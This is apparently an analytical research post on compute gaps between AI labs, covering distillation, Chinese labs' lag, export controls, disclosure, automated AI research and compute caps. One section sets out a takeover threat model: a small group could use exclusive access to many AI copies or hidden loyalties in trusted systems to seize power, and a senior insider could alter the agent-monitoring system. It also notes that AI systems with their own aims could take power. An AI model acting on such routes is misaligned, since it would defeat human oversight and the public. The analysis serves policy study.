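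Supply also limits Huawei's clusters. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its best Ascend 910 chips in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. By the peak speeds above, those 600,000 chips equal about 190,000 of the chips in Nvidia's NVL72 racks. Huawei has to divide them among all its customers, including those who want them for serving. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware cited a Reuters report that Z.ai had delayed models after losing access to advanced chips, mainly because of tighter rules on renting Nvidia hardware abroad. Ascend chips had evidently not replaced the computing power Z.ai lost.

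### When a rival can buy around the advantage

The cases suggest a practical test. A hardware advantage limits a rival only if no purchase the rival can make in time gives it the same amount of useful work. To apply the test, start with the smallest fast group the method needs. A model that runs well on 72 linked chips gives little advantage to the owner of 9,600. Then estimate how many chips the rival would need:

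rival's chips = leader's chips × (leader's peak speed ÷ rival's peak speed) × (leader's utilisation ÷ rival's utilisation)

If a rival had identical chips and a network that made training 10% slower, it would need 10% more chips, or could simply wait 10% longer. A company using Ascend 910 chips would need far more. Suppose a leader trains on 100,000 of the chips in Nvidia's NVL72 racks at 40% of peak speed, and Ascend reaches 30%. The rival needs

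100,000 × (2.5 ÷ 0.78) × (40 ÷ 30) ≈ 430,000 chips

The Ascend chips would draw about 620 megawatts, compared with 200 for the leader's chips, and would take up more than two thirds of Huawei's planned output for 2026. Nobody has shown that a single run on that many Ascend chips would work, so the number needed could be higher.

The last step is to check who would sell the chips, how soon and on what terms:

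| Rival and task | Way round | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Small company, RL on an open-weight model | Rent a few machines | Cost, usually modest |
| Anthropic, frontier training | Lease TPUs and other chips | Money, waiting time, priority given to the supplier's own needs |
| Chinese company, serving a large model | CloudMatrix | Number of chips |
| Chinese company, frontier training | Several times as many Ascend chips | Number of chips, software, untested scale |

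Most companies can't afford what the second row requires. Tom's Hardware calculated that Anthropic's five largest compute deals would cost about $103 billion a year once delivered, more than twice its annualized revenue in mid-2026. Waiting time matters even for companies that can pay, because Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months in advance. If a method gives its inventor a one-year advantage, a rival that has to order hardware first may get it only after the inventor has moved on to the next method.

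## Chinese laboratories with a fraction of American compute

Chinese developers are the best available test of how far a rival can get with much less compute. They read the same papers as American laboratories and employ strong researchers, but US export controls bar them from buying Nvidia's best chips. The United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, according to a late 2026 podcast episode from 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit that covers AI risks. Even so, the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier.

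80,000 Hours gives no source for the 16, but the number almost certainly comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank whose work the episode also cites. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains that IFP compared the top American laboratories with Chinese ones and counted the compute that the Chinese laboratories rent abroad, so the 16 isn't really a national figure.

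The gap between the two countries seems to be much smaller than the gap between their laboratories. A Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025, cited by the law and security policy website Just Security, gave the United States about 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14%, a ratio of 5.3 to 1. But a laboratory can't train on chips that another company is using, and Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier laboratories. The ratio between laboratories also depends on which companies are compared. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, while Alibaba has a large cloud business.

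### How long the lag should be

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. Suppose that a model's abilities depend only on effective compute, which grows at the same rate on both sides. A laboratory with a sixteenth of the leader's compute then reaches the leader's present position once its own effective compute has grown 16-fold:

lag in years = ln(compute gap) ÷ ln(yearly growth in compute × yearly growth in efficiency)

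If frontier compute grows fivefold a year and methods don't improve, the lag is ln 16 ÷ ln 5, or 1.7 years. If methods also become three times as efficient each year for everyone, the lag is ln 16 ÷ ln 15, or about one year. These growth rates are rough. Hampton (2025), in *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?*, quotes estimates that the compute for top models doubles every six months (fourfold a year) and that the compute needed for a fixed result halves every eight to nine months (an efficiency gain of about 2.7-fold a year).

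| Yearly growth | Lag with a gap of 16 | Lag with a gap of 5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute × 5, no gain in efficiency | 21 months | 12 months |
| Compute × 5, efficiency × 3 | 12 months | 7 months |
| Compute × 4, efficiency × 2.7 | 14 months | 8 months |

IFP estimates that a 16-fold gap should produce a lag of about 13 months. Epoch AI has measured an average lag of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. The national ratio would predict the measured lag almost exactly, but this is probably a coincidence, since no laboratory has a whole country's chips.

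The calculation may also underestimate the follower's lag, because it assumes that better methods help all laboratories equally. Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest improvements help most at high compute. If they are right, a laboratory with a sixteenth of the leader's compute should be more than a year behind.

Better efficiency shortens the lag but does not close the compute gap. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explain why in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). An access effect lets more developers afford to reach a given level of performance, while a performance effect lets every developer reach a higher level with the compute it has.

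Suppose the leader has 16 units of compute and the follower has one, neither gets any more, and methods become three times as efficient each year. A model that takes 16 units to train today will take 5.3 next year and 1.8 the year after. After about two and a half years, the follower can train it with its single unit. By then, the leader's 16 units will do as much as about 250 units do today. The follower gains abilities it couldn't reach before, but the leader still reaches each new one first.

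The follower would need either more chips or methods that improve faster than the leader's to overtake it. Epoch AI doubts that laboratories with little compute will innovate faster, because experiments also take compute and richer laboratories can pay more for talent. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, says compute shortages leave researchers in China less free to try new ideas.

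### Distillation and other ways of following

IFP attributes the short lag to distillation, which it estimates recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months. Halving the lag is equivalent to reducing the compute gap from 16-fold to fourfold, so distillation would have the same effect as four times as many chips. Epoch AI reached a similar answer, weakly guessing that distillation makes a follower's compute go several times further but not ten times.

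The two estimates are not fully independent, because both draw on DeepSeek's experiments in distilling R1 into Qwen models. The savings in those experiments were far larger in mathematics than in graduate-level science, so any single number depends heavily on which subjects it covers.

Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimated that the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times. The article puts the current gap at three to six months, so his estimate implies a gap of less than 12 months. The article doesn't explain how he reached his estimate, which is so close to IFP's that both may be based on some of the same evidence.

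Distillation could plausibly matter this much because it is a shortcut through post-training, on which American laboratories now spend the most compute. Qian cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and will take 55% by late 2026, while pretraining falls from 67% to 7%. This estimate may be the source of the claim that American companies spend more than half their compute on reinforcement learning (RL) and related techniques.

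Others think the effect is smaller. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a US House committee in April 2026 that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent and doesn't fully explain Chinese progress. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post, argues that a stronger model's outputs give a good head start on reasoning but are not the main driver. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that much distillation consists of using a strong model to clean up existing data, which many models can do. Moonshot has told Chinese media that its Kimi K3 model improved because of architectural changes, not distillation. Moonshot has an interest in saying so, just as Anthropic does in attributing Chinese progress to distillation and loopholes in export controls.

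ChinaTalk prefers the term "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind others. A follower can also buy training data and RL environments a few months after the leaders, often far more cheaply. It can read papers, hear which techniques worked and hire people who used them. ChinaTalk therefore suspects that following shortens the lag by somewhat more than IFP's figure of 6.5 months, and estimates that Chinese laboratories would be 13 to 14 months behind without these advantages.

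Open publication alone probably can't produce such a gain. Epoch AI notes that published ideas flow in both directions, so American laboratories also benefit from DeepSeek's papers. Even a laboratory that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept improving.

### Putting scarce chips into a few runs

A company with few chips can still build one excellent model by devoting most of them to it. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares such a company to a factory with fewer production lines, which can still make a flagship product, but not many of them. Export controls therefore affect a whole industry more than any single training run.

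Denain and Wu's figures for the share of research compute that went into training released models (9.6% at OpenAI) allow a rough estimate of how much this helps. If MiniMax and Z.ai each had a sixteenth of OpenAI's research compute, their gaps in training compute would be

MiniMax: 16 × 9.6 ÷ 22.6 ≈ 7

Z.ai: 16 × 9.6 ÷ 12.3 ≈ 12

With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, the expected lag falls from 12 months to between 8 and 11 months. The figures come from different periods, and MiniMax's share is uncertain, so concentration probably explains some but not all of the short lag.

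Observers disagree about how large Chinese training runs are. Mint, an Indian newspaper, reported in mid-2025 that the best-funded Chinese laboratories were still launching runs similar in size to Western ones. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in total and OpenAI's o1 perhaps ten times as much, though it calls the o1 figure speculative.

### Rented and smuggled chips

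The United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours. Chinese laboratories narrow that gap by using American chips, which will supply about two thirds of Chinese AI compute by the end of 2027. China's top developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, still rely mainly on Nvidia, according to Blablová and Rahman of Epoch AI. In *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

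Some of the American chips reach China legally. Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and design cards in 2026 because they fall just under the export limits. Renting is the largest channel, and most of the rented compute is in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives full of training data, because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it.

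Rented chips help explain why the compute gap between laboratories is 16-fold instead of closer to 50-fold. They can't explain why the lag is shorter than a 16-fold gap implies, because IFP had already counted them. Smuggled chips might explain it, if IFP's count missed them. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling.

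### How reliable the half-year is

The lag may be longer than it appears on public benchmarks. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, from June 2026, reports an analysis by Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, in which Chinese models trailed American ones by four to six months on public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can read, but by eight to ten months on private ones. Ihle thinks Chinese laboratories may be training for the public tests, possibly without meaning to. A US government study in May found a similar gap.

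Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released that month, partly fits the pattern. It was about seven months behind on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and a year behind on SimpleBench, which tests common sense with trick questions. But it beat OpenAI's two-month-old GPT-5.5 on a new test of office work that it could not have been trained for.

Comparing release dates also understates the lag, because American laboratories often use their best models internally for months before release, while Chinese ones tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds about two months to correct for this. Adding this to the private-benchmark figures gives a lag of 10 to 12 months, close to the lag expected from the compute gap. If the private-benchmark and release-date corrections are both right, little difference remains between the measured and expected lags for distillation to explain.

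Open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, look closer to closed models on other measures. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimated in September 2026 that they were 4.4 months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and it based its estimate only on the length of task a model can complete.

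### The restrictions of late 2026

In late 2026 the United States began to restrict Chinese laboratories' access to both distillation and rented chips. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report, puts the threshold at roughly 750 H100 chips.

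That threshold would block a large pretraining run but still allow a good deal of post-training. At 35% of peak speed, 750 H100s would do about 2 × 10^24 FLOP in three months, a little over half of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining. R1's 147,000 chip-hours would take 750 similar chips only about eight days.

The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for some American companies. Data centres that already served Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and the department will decide case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

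People familiar with two of the companies described the effects to Reuters:

- Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date, partly because of better safeguards against distillation. The new rule could delay the model until early 2027 or later.
- Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects 12 or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until the middle of 2027.

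Moonshot is especially exposed because it prefers to rent compute abroad. One of the sources said the compute available in China couldn't make up the loss. Moonshot reportedly gave up a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre. It is looking for compute in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

The gap between Chinese and American models might grow to nine months, according to a November 2026 Tom's Hardware article that doesn't name the source of the estimate. The article reports that the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Part of that difference comes from new tests on which Chinese models do worse. A nine-month lag would be well within the range Epoch AI has recorded since 2023, so it wouldn't by itself show that the restrictions had worked.

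### Why the causes can't be separated yet

Anthropic announced its strongest defences against distillation on 12 October, and the rule on rented chips followed five weeks later, so either could have caused any slowdown that winter. Chan told VOA that losing access to American models' answers should slow post-training, and so affect the next update, while losing rented chips should slow the large pretraining runs behind the next flagship model.

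That distinction helps explain Z.ai's missed date. Lost compute can't have been the main cause, because the company missed the date too soon after the rule. It was also attempting a much larger model than before. GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion weights, while GLM-5.4, which came out in late November, builds on a model with 750 billion. OpenAI ran into serious trouble training GPT-4.5 even though it had plenty of chips.

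Companies are also adapting to the restrictions, which weakens the effect of each one. Moonshot has begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models because Anthropic's and OpenAI's have become harder to use, according to Reuters' source. Chip shortages had already pushed some laboratories towards distillation, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, so losing rented chips could make them want to distil more.

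Comparing Chinese companies over 2027 might show more clearly whether lost compute or lost distillation is the main problem, because they depend on each to different degrees. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas Nvidia chips, while other Chinese developers mix Nvidia and domestic hardware. If lost compute is the main problem, Moonshot and Alibaba should fall behind DeepSeek and Z.ai, which have been working with Huawei. If lost distillation is the main problem, ByteDance should lose the least, since it has banned the practice.

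However, no company makes a clean comparison. ByteDance also runs a cluster of Nvidia chips in Norway and has far more money than the start-ups. Huawei's chips may fail at long training runs, as they reportedly did for DeepSeek in 2025, which would slow DeepSeek and Z.ai for a different reason. Triolo calls 2027 a critical year for learning whether domestic systems can sustain such runs.

### Chips for users

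A laboratory can also train a good model and then lack the chips to run it for customers. Moonshot's Kimi K2 topped the rankings for open models after its release in July 2025, but within days the company was apologising for how slowly the model ran. Mint reported that slowdowns, usage limits and dropped connections were becoming common at Chinese laboratories, and that DeepSeek had delayed its next model to avoid the same problems.

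The shortage arose because the United States stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip in China in April 2025. The H20 had been the usual choice there for running models. The US government reversed the decision in July, but Nvidia didn't expect to meet Chinese demand until the end of the year.

Mint argues that chips for running models limit the growth of Chinese AI more than chips for training them. A company pays for a training run once and can earn the money back over the life of the model, but if it loses money on every answer, more customers increase the loss.

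In June 2026, Hindustan Times reported that Chinese services still had interruptions and slowed down at busy times. Long answers make the problem worse. In a study by Du Zheng of Georgia Tech and colleagues, a DeepSeek model used 23 times as many tokens as an OpenAI model to get essentially the same result on the same tasks. If the two models ran equally fast on the same chips, DeepSeek would need 23 times as many chips to serve the same number of users.

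Publishing a model's weights partly makes up for a lab's shortage of chips, because cloud companies with more chips can run the model for users. This helps less as models grow. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla suggests running it on at least 64 chips.

Releasing weights for free also brings in little money to buy more chips. 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many models, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 were open-weight, and seven of those were Chinese. But the Linux Foundation found that closed models took 96% of the revenue there from May to September 2025.

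## Which insider advantages survive disclosure

Learning how a leader did something helped rivals most when they already had everything else the advance needed. The table compares the nine cases. Its cost column covers only the last run or purchase, not the work it built on, and several of the figures are rough estimates.

| Case | What outsiders got | What the copier already had to own | Cost of the final step | What stayed with the leader |
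|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning by reinforcement learning (o1 to R1) | Proof that it worked, rough idea of the method | Strong base model, post-training software | $294,000 | A few months' lead, better recall of facts |
| Distillation (s1) | A stronger model's answers | Capable student model | $14 | Unreleased models, means to build the next teacher |
| Cheaper pretraining (DeepSeek-V3) | Weights, design, some software | Good training text, cluster with fast links | $5.6 million for a run like V3's | Its data, software tuned to its chips |
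| The transformer | The complete method | Compute on the leader's scale, for the full gain | Same as the leader's run | A bigger gain at larger scale |
| Larger pretraining (GPT-4.5) | Published scaling rules | Very large clusters, engineers who can link them | About $320 million, at ten times GPT-4's compute | Broad factual knowledge |
| Larger-scale reinforcement learning (Grok 4) | The general method | Strong base model, many training tasks | Perhaps $70 million to $700 million | Compute for the next increase |
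| Coding agents (Composer 2) | An open-weight base model, published methods | Training environments and machines to run them | Perhaps $20 million to $95 million | Usage data, a lead on long tasks |
| Google's TPU pods | The design, years late | Factory capacity, memory, software | About $25,000 per chip | First call on the chips |
| Chinese laboratories | Papers, answers to distil, rented chips | Skilled researchers, some chips | Varies | Roughly half a year, more chips for users |

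The $14 paid for training that helped s1 use knowledge it already had, while someone copying GPT-4.5 would have to pay to train the knowledge into the model.

### Five tests for a new advance

Five questions account for most of the differences between the cases:

- Does the advance work on an open-weight model that already exists? R1's method does, so later copiers could download the expensive part. GPT-4.5's improvement was the base model itself.
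- Does the gain shrink at small scale? Rotary position encoding helps small models at least as much as large ones. The transformer's advantage over older designs seems to grow with compute.
- Can outsiders see the outputs? If they can, they can distil them, even when the developer hides the reasoning.
- Does it need private data or scarce hardware? Cursor's suggestion feature depends on a constant stream of reactions from its users.
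- How much compute does it take to run? Long reasoning can be cheap to train and still cost too much to serve.

The questions come from the same nine cases, so they naturally fit them. Their answers can also change. For example, the first answer for R1's method would change if developers stopped releasing weights.

It is still unclear whether reinforcement learning (RL) depends on scale. Forethought thinks it probably does, partly because RL works so poorly on small models. But nobody has measured how RL's gain changes with compute as cleanly as the MIT team did for pretraining. RL comes last, after so many choices about data and pretraining that its effect is hard to isolate. Its main benefit may also be better performance on unfamiliar tasks, which researchers have no agreed way to test.

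### What rivals would gain from full publication

People inside a laboratory may be using an advance that nobody outside has seen. Rivals cannot distil an unreleased model because it has no public outputs, so they lose the cheapest way of copying it. They may not even know the model exists, in which case they have no particular reason to try the method behind it.

Staff can use a new model well before customers can. The median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI agents rose from about $150 in July 2026 to roughly $600 by late August, according to a chart reproduced by Willison (2026). He guesses that the jump began when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, they had it about a month before the public did.

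Now suppose that a laboratory publishes four of its assets in full tomorrow:

| Asset | What rivals gain at once | What they gain later | What they still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training recipe | Knowledge of what works and what fails | Most of the improvement, after adjusting the recipe | A better base model, compute for larger RL runs |
| Larger pretrained model, with weights | Use of the model, if they have the chips | Their own versions, and smaller models distilled from it | Means to train its successor |
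| Private data set | The files | A better model, after training on them | Fresh data from users |
| Capacity to run very many copies | Almost nothing | Similar capacity, if they can buy or rent it | The leader's chips |

The recipe would spread fastest, but adapting it to a different base model would still cost money. Testing four learning rates for Olmo 3 took about 37,000 chip-hours, or $74,000 at $2 an hour, which is a small expense for a company but a serious one for a university group.

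A rival that has only a description of the larger model has to pay for the whole pretraining run to copy it. If the developer also publishes the weights, the rival can skip that run and read the model's full reasoning, which the developer would normally hide.

Rivals can use a published data set quite cheaply. Training a model with 32 billion active weights on a trillion tokens takes about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, or roughly $540,000 of H100 time at 20% utilisation. The bigger obstacle may be legal, since records of how customers write software contain the customers' own code. The data would also lose value as users moved on to new tools and tasks, while the original owner kept collecting more.

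A full account of how a laboratory runs thousands of agents would save rivals some engineering work, but they would still need chips to run their own agents. Even with identical weights and software, a rival with a sixteenth of the leader's chips can run only a sixteenth as many copies of the model.

### What a 16-fold compute advantage leaves behind

Multiplying each laboratory's compute by its gain from a method shows the effect of publishing that method. Suppose the leader has 16 units of compute and the rival has one.

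If a method multiplies effective compute by 10 at any scale, a leader with 16 units of compute has 160 effective units while the method is secret, and a rival with one unit has one. After disclosure the rival has 10, so the leader's advantage falls from 160-fold to 16-fold.

For a compute-dependent method, suppose that the gain is 10 for the rival and grows with compute to the power 0.3. The leader's gain is then

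10 × 16^0.3 ≈ 23

| Type of method | Leader's gain | Rival's gain once it knows | Ratio while secret | Ratio after disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-independent | 10 | 10 | 160 to 1 | 16 to 1 |
| Compute-dependent | 23 | 10 | 368 to 1 | 37 to 1 |

Disclosure closes a tenfold gap in both cases, but with the compute-dependent method the rival ends up further behind than the 16 to 1 ratio before anyone had the idea. If the method gave no benefit at the rival's scale (a gain of 1), the ratio would be 37 to 1 both before and after publication.

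The exponent of 0.3 is an assumption. The curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to LSTMs and transformers imply about 0.39, which would leave the rival behind by a factor of 47, but they extrapolated those curves a very long way. Many useful improvements have an exponent near zero.

The ratios also convert into time lags. If everyone's effective compute grows 15-fold a year, from five times the compute and three times the efficiency, the rival is 22 months behind while a compute-independent method is secret and 12 months behind once it is published. For the compute-dependent method, the lag falls from 26 months to 16. In both cases, publication shortens the lag by about ten months, minus the time the rival needs to train a model with the new method.

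### Turning compute into research staff

If AI agents can do research, a lab with more chips also has more researchers. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any given time in August (Raj, *AI is now building AI*). A rival with a sixteenth of the chips could run about 1,900.

Anthropic also said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

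The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic arrived at the figure that Claude leads 26% of the company's internal AI R&D work. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records, had Claude study how much AI each one involved, and had a separate Claude model rate them. Nobody outside the company has checked the ratings. Even if they are right, the 26% measures who does the work, not how much faster it goes.

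More agents probably don't speed up research in proportion. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said that human code review had already become its bottleneck. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost more at the start, about $2,500 for each 1% of speed, but kept finding improvements for longer. The agents' results come from one run on one task, so they are weak evidence about research in general. If we assume that research output grows with the square root of the number of agents, 16 times as many agents would produce four times as much.

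Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists, asked whether this use of AI could make progress speed up by itself, with no growth in staff or chips. In their model, that happens if

return to research × effect of AI ability on research × effect of better algorithms on AI ability > 1

The return to research is set at 1, because research effort and the efficiency of training methods have both roughly tripled each year. The last factor is estimated at 6.5, with AI ability measured in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the product of the three factors to exceed 1, the middle factor must exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive.

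The team estimates the actual figure at about 9% per point. Anthropic's engineers reported being four times as productive with Claude Mythos Preview, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gave little or no clear speed-up when it came out. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives ln 4 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.09. The team thinks fourfold is probably an overestimate, which would make the true figure lower, but it also thinks the effect of each point is growing.

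The conclusion depends heavily on the first factor. The paper also lists Anson Ho's estimate that training methods become ten times as efficient each year, counting post-training and data as well as pretraining. With that number, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%, so the estimated 9% would be enough. A faster rise in research effort would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, so the share must have started at 1% or less, but nobody outside the company knows what it is now. We can't tell from these data whether the laboratories are above or below the threshold. Two of the paper's authors wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

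Revenue may add to the insider's advantage. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which better AI raises output, which pays for more research. In the simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produced explosive growth within six years. A leading company goes through a smaller version of this loop whenever revenue from a better model pays for more chips, and a rival that only reads its papers gets none of that revenue.

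### Exclusive access as a source of power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that advanced AI could let a small group seize control of a country. They point out that coups have so far needed soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate, and that many attempts have failed because enough of them refused. AI systems that can do those people's jobs would remove that check.

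A person or small group could use AI to seize power in three ways. A head of state or company could openly deploy AI that is loyal to one person, or someone could build hidden loyalties into systems that other people trust. The third way is through exclusive access to the most capable AI. If AI research speeds up sharply, the leading project could quickly get far ahead of everyone else, and a few people inside it could put huge numbers of AI copies to work on strategy, hacking or weapons design. Other people would have no comparable AI to help them notice the plan or defend themselves.

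The ability to run many copies of a model matters more to this argument than any secret method. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, according to The Decoder, companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Fewer people could then refuse an order.

There are good reasons to doubt that a six-month lead would give a plotter much advantage, because governments and companies would have systems that are only slightly weaker. The leading laboratories are close together, and the best Chinese models seem to be less than a year behind. However, six months would matter much more if progress accelerated. Cunningham and colleagues similarly warn that small differences in technical skill between companies or countries could turn into large differences in power.

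An acceleration might also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is likely to improve fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics. Commanding an army or keeping a bureaucracy obedient is not that kind of task, but hacking partly is, so even a narrow lead could be dangerous.

Physical and political limits would also slow a plotter down. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* quotes the company's observation that no amount of intelligence can make an election happen sooner than a constitution allows. That is a better argument against sudden change in ordinary life than against a coup, because coup leaders wouldn't wait for an election.

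Employees might notice and object, depending on how much of the agents' work they see. At Anthropic, software checks every agent action and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a person, according to Raj. Anthropic built this system to catch agents doing dangerous things, and a senior person with authority over it might be able to change what it looks for.

The plotters would also have to trust AI systems they couldn't easily check. If those systems had aims of their own, giving them soldiers' and officials' jobs could make it easier for them to take power from the plotters. That risk could deter a careful plotter, but it makes an attempt more dangerous for everyone else.

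### Disclosure rules and limits on compute

Disclosure can mean telling outsiders what a laboratory has, or giving them the means to copy it. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic has promised to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its own employees'. The evaluators could report that a powerful unreleased model exists and who is using it, without telling rivals how to build it. That would make a plot harder to hide, but the company would keep most of its advantage. The arrangement also depends on the company continuing to let the evaluators in.

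Cunningham and colleagues suggest figures that companies could publish safely, including how fast their training methods improve, how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and agents, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Anthropic already publishes some figures of this kind, reporting that about 6% of its AI research compute went to safety work in one week of July. Regulators could track that number over time, and it is of little use to rivals.

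Publishing recipes would equalise more, but it might also speed up the whole field. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models this with a number that compares how much a gain in AI ability helps later research with how much harder further progress becomes. Above 1, each gain leads to a larger one in the next development cycle. If two laboratories each had a value of 0.8 (an invented figure), their gains would die away. If each also passed on 0.3 to the other by sharing its methods, the total would be 1.1 and both would accelerate. The model's values have not yet been measured, so the size of the effect is unknown, but the model gives a reason to disclose some recipes only to evaluators.

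In the same model, extra compute speeds up progress but doesn't change whether that progress feeds on itself. Even when progress does feed on itself, the time it takes to build each new generation of AI limits the speed of the feedback.

Limits on compute affect the part of the lead that publication leaves alone. The table applies two of them to the 16-to-1 example:

| | Compute-independent method, secret / disclosed | Compute-dependent method, secret / disclosed |
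|---|---|---|
| No change in compute | 160 / 16 | 368 / 37 |
| Rival gets four times as much compute | 40 / 4 | 92 / 6 |
| Leader limited to the rival's training compute | 10 / 1 | 10 / 1 |

In the compute-dependent case, giving the rival four times the compute cuts the remaining lead from 37 to 6, because the rival also gains more from the method. Limiting the leader's compute fully equalises training only if the method is also public. Otherwise, the leader would stay ten times ahead for as long as it could keep the method secret.

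Forethought argues that limits on the size of training runs would work better than people expect. It cites a proposed international agreement that would cap runs at 10^24 FLOP and also restrict research, on the assumption that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold each year. At that rate, a run at the cap in five years would match a run of about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP using today's methods. If efficiency at fixed compute instead doubles every 13 months, the pace Forethought derived for small runs, the equivalent would be about a tenth of that. There would then be less need to restrict research, which is harder to enforce than a cap on compute and is normally a bad idea, according to the proposal.

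Forethought is more sceptical of the opposite approach, a plan called *AI 2040* that would let training runs grow to 10^32 FLOP by 2035 while slowing the discovery of new methods. Larger runs make compute-dependent methods easier to find, so secrecy and research limits would probably both get harder to maintain.

Cunningham and colleagues raise a problem for compute caps. Researchers may have found so many methods that favour large runs because companies kept making their runs larger. If compute were fixed, researchers would have reason to look for methods that suit small runs, as university groups already do. Past progress at small scale might therefore understate what a capped industry could achieve.

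A cap on training runs would also not reduce a leader's advantage in running copies. If the cap held the leader to its rival's training compute, the leader could still run 16 times as many agents on its other chips, unless the cap covered those too.
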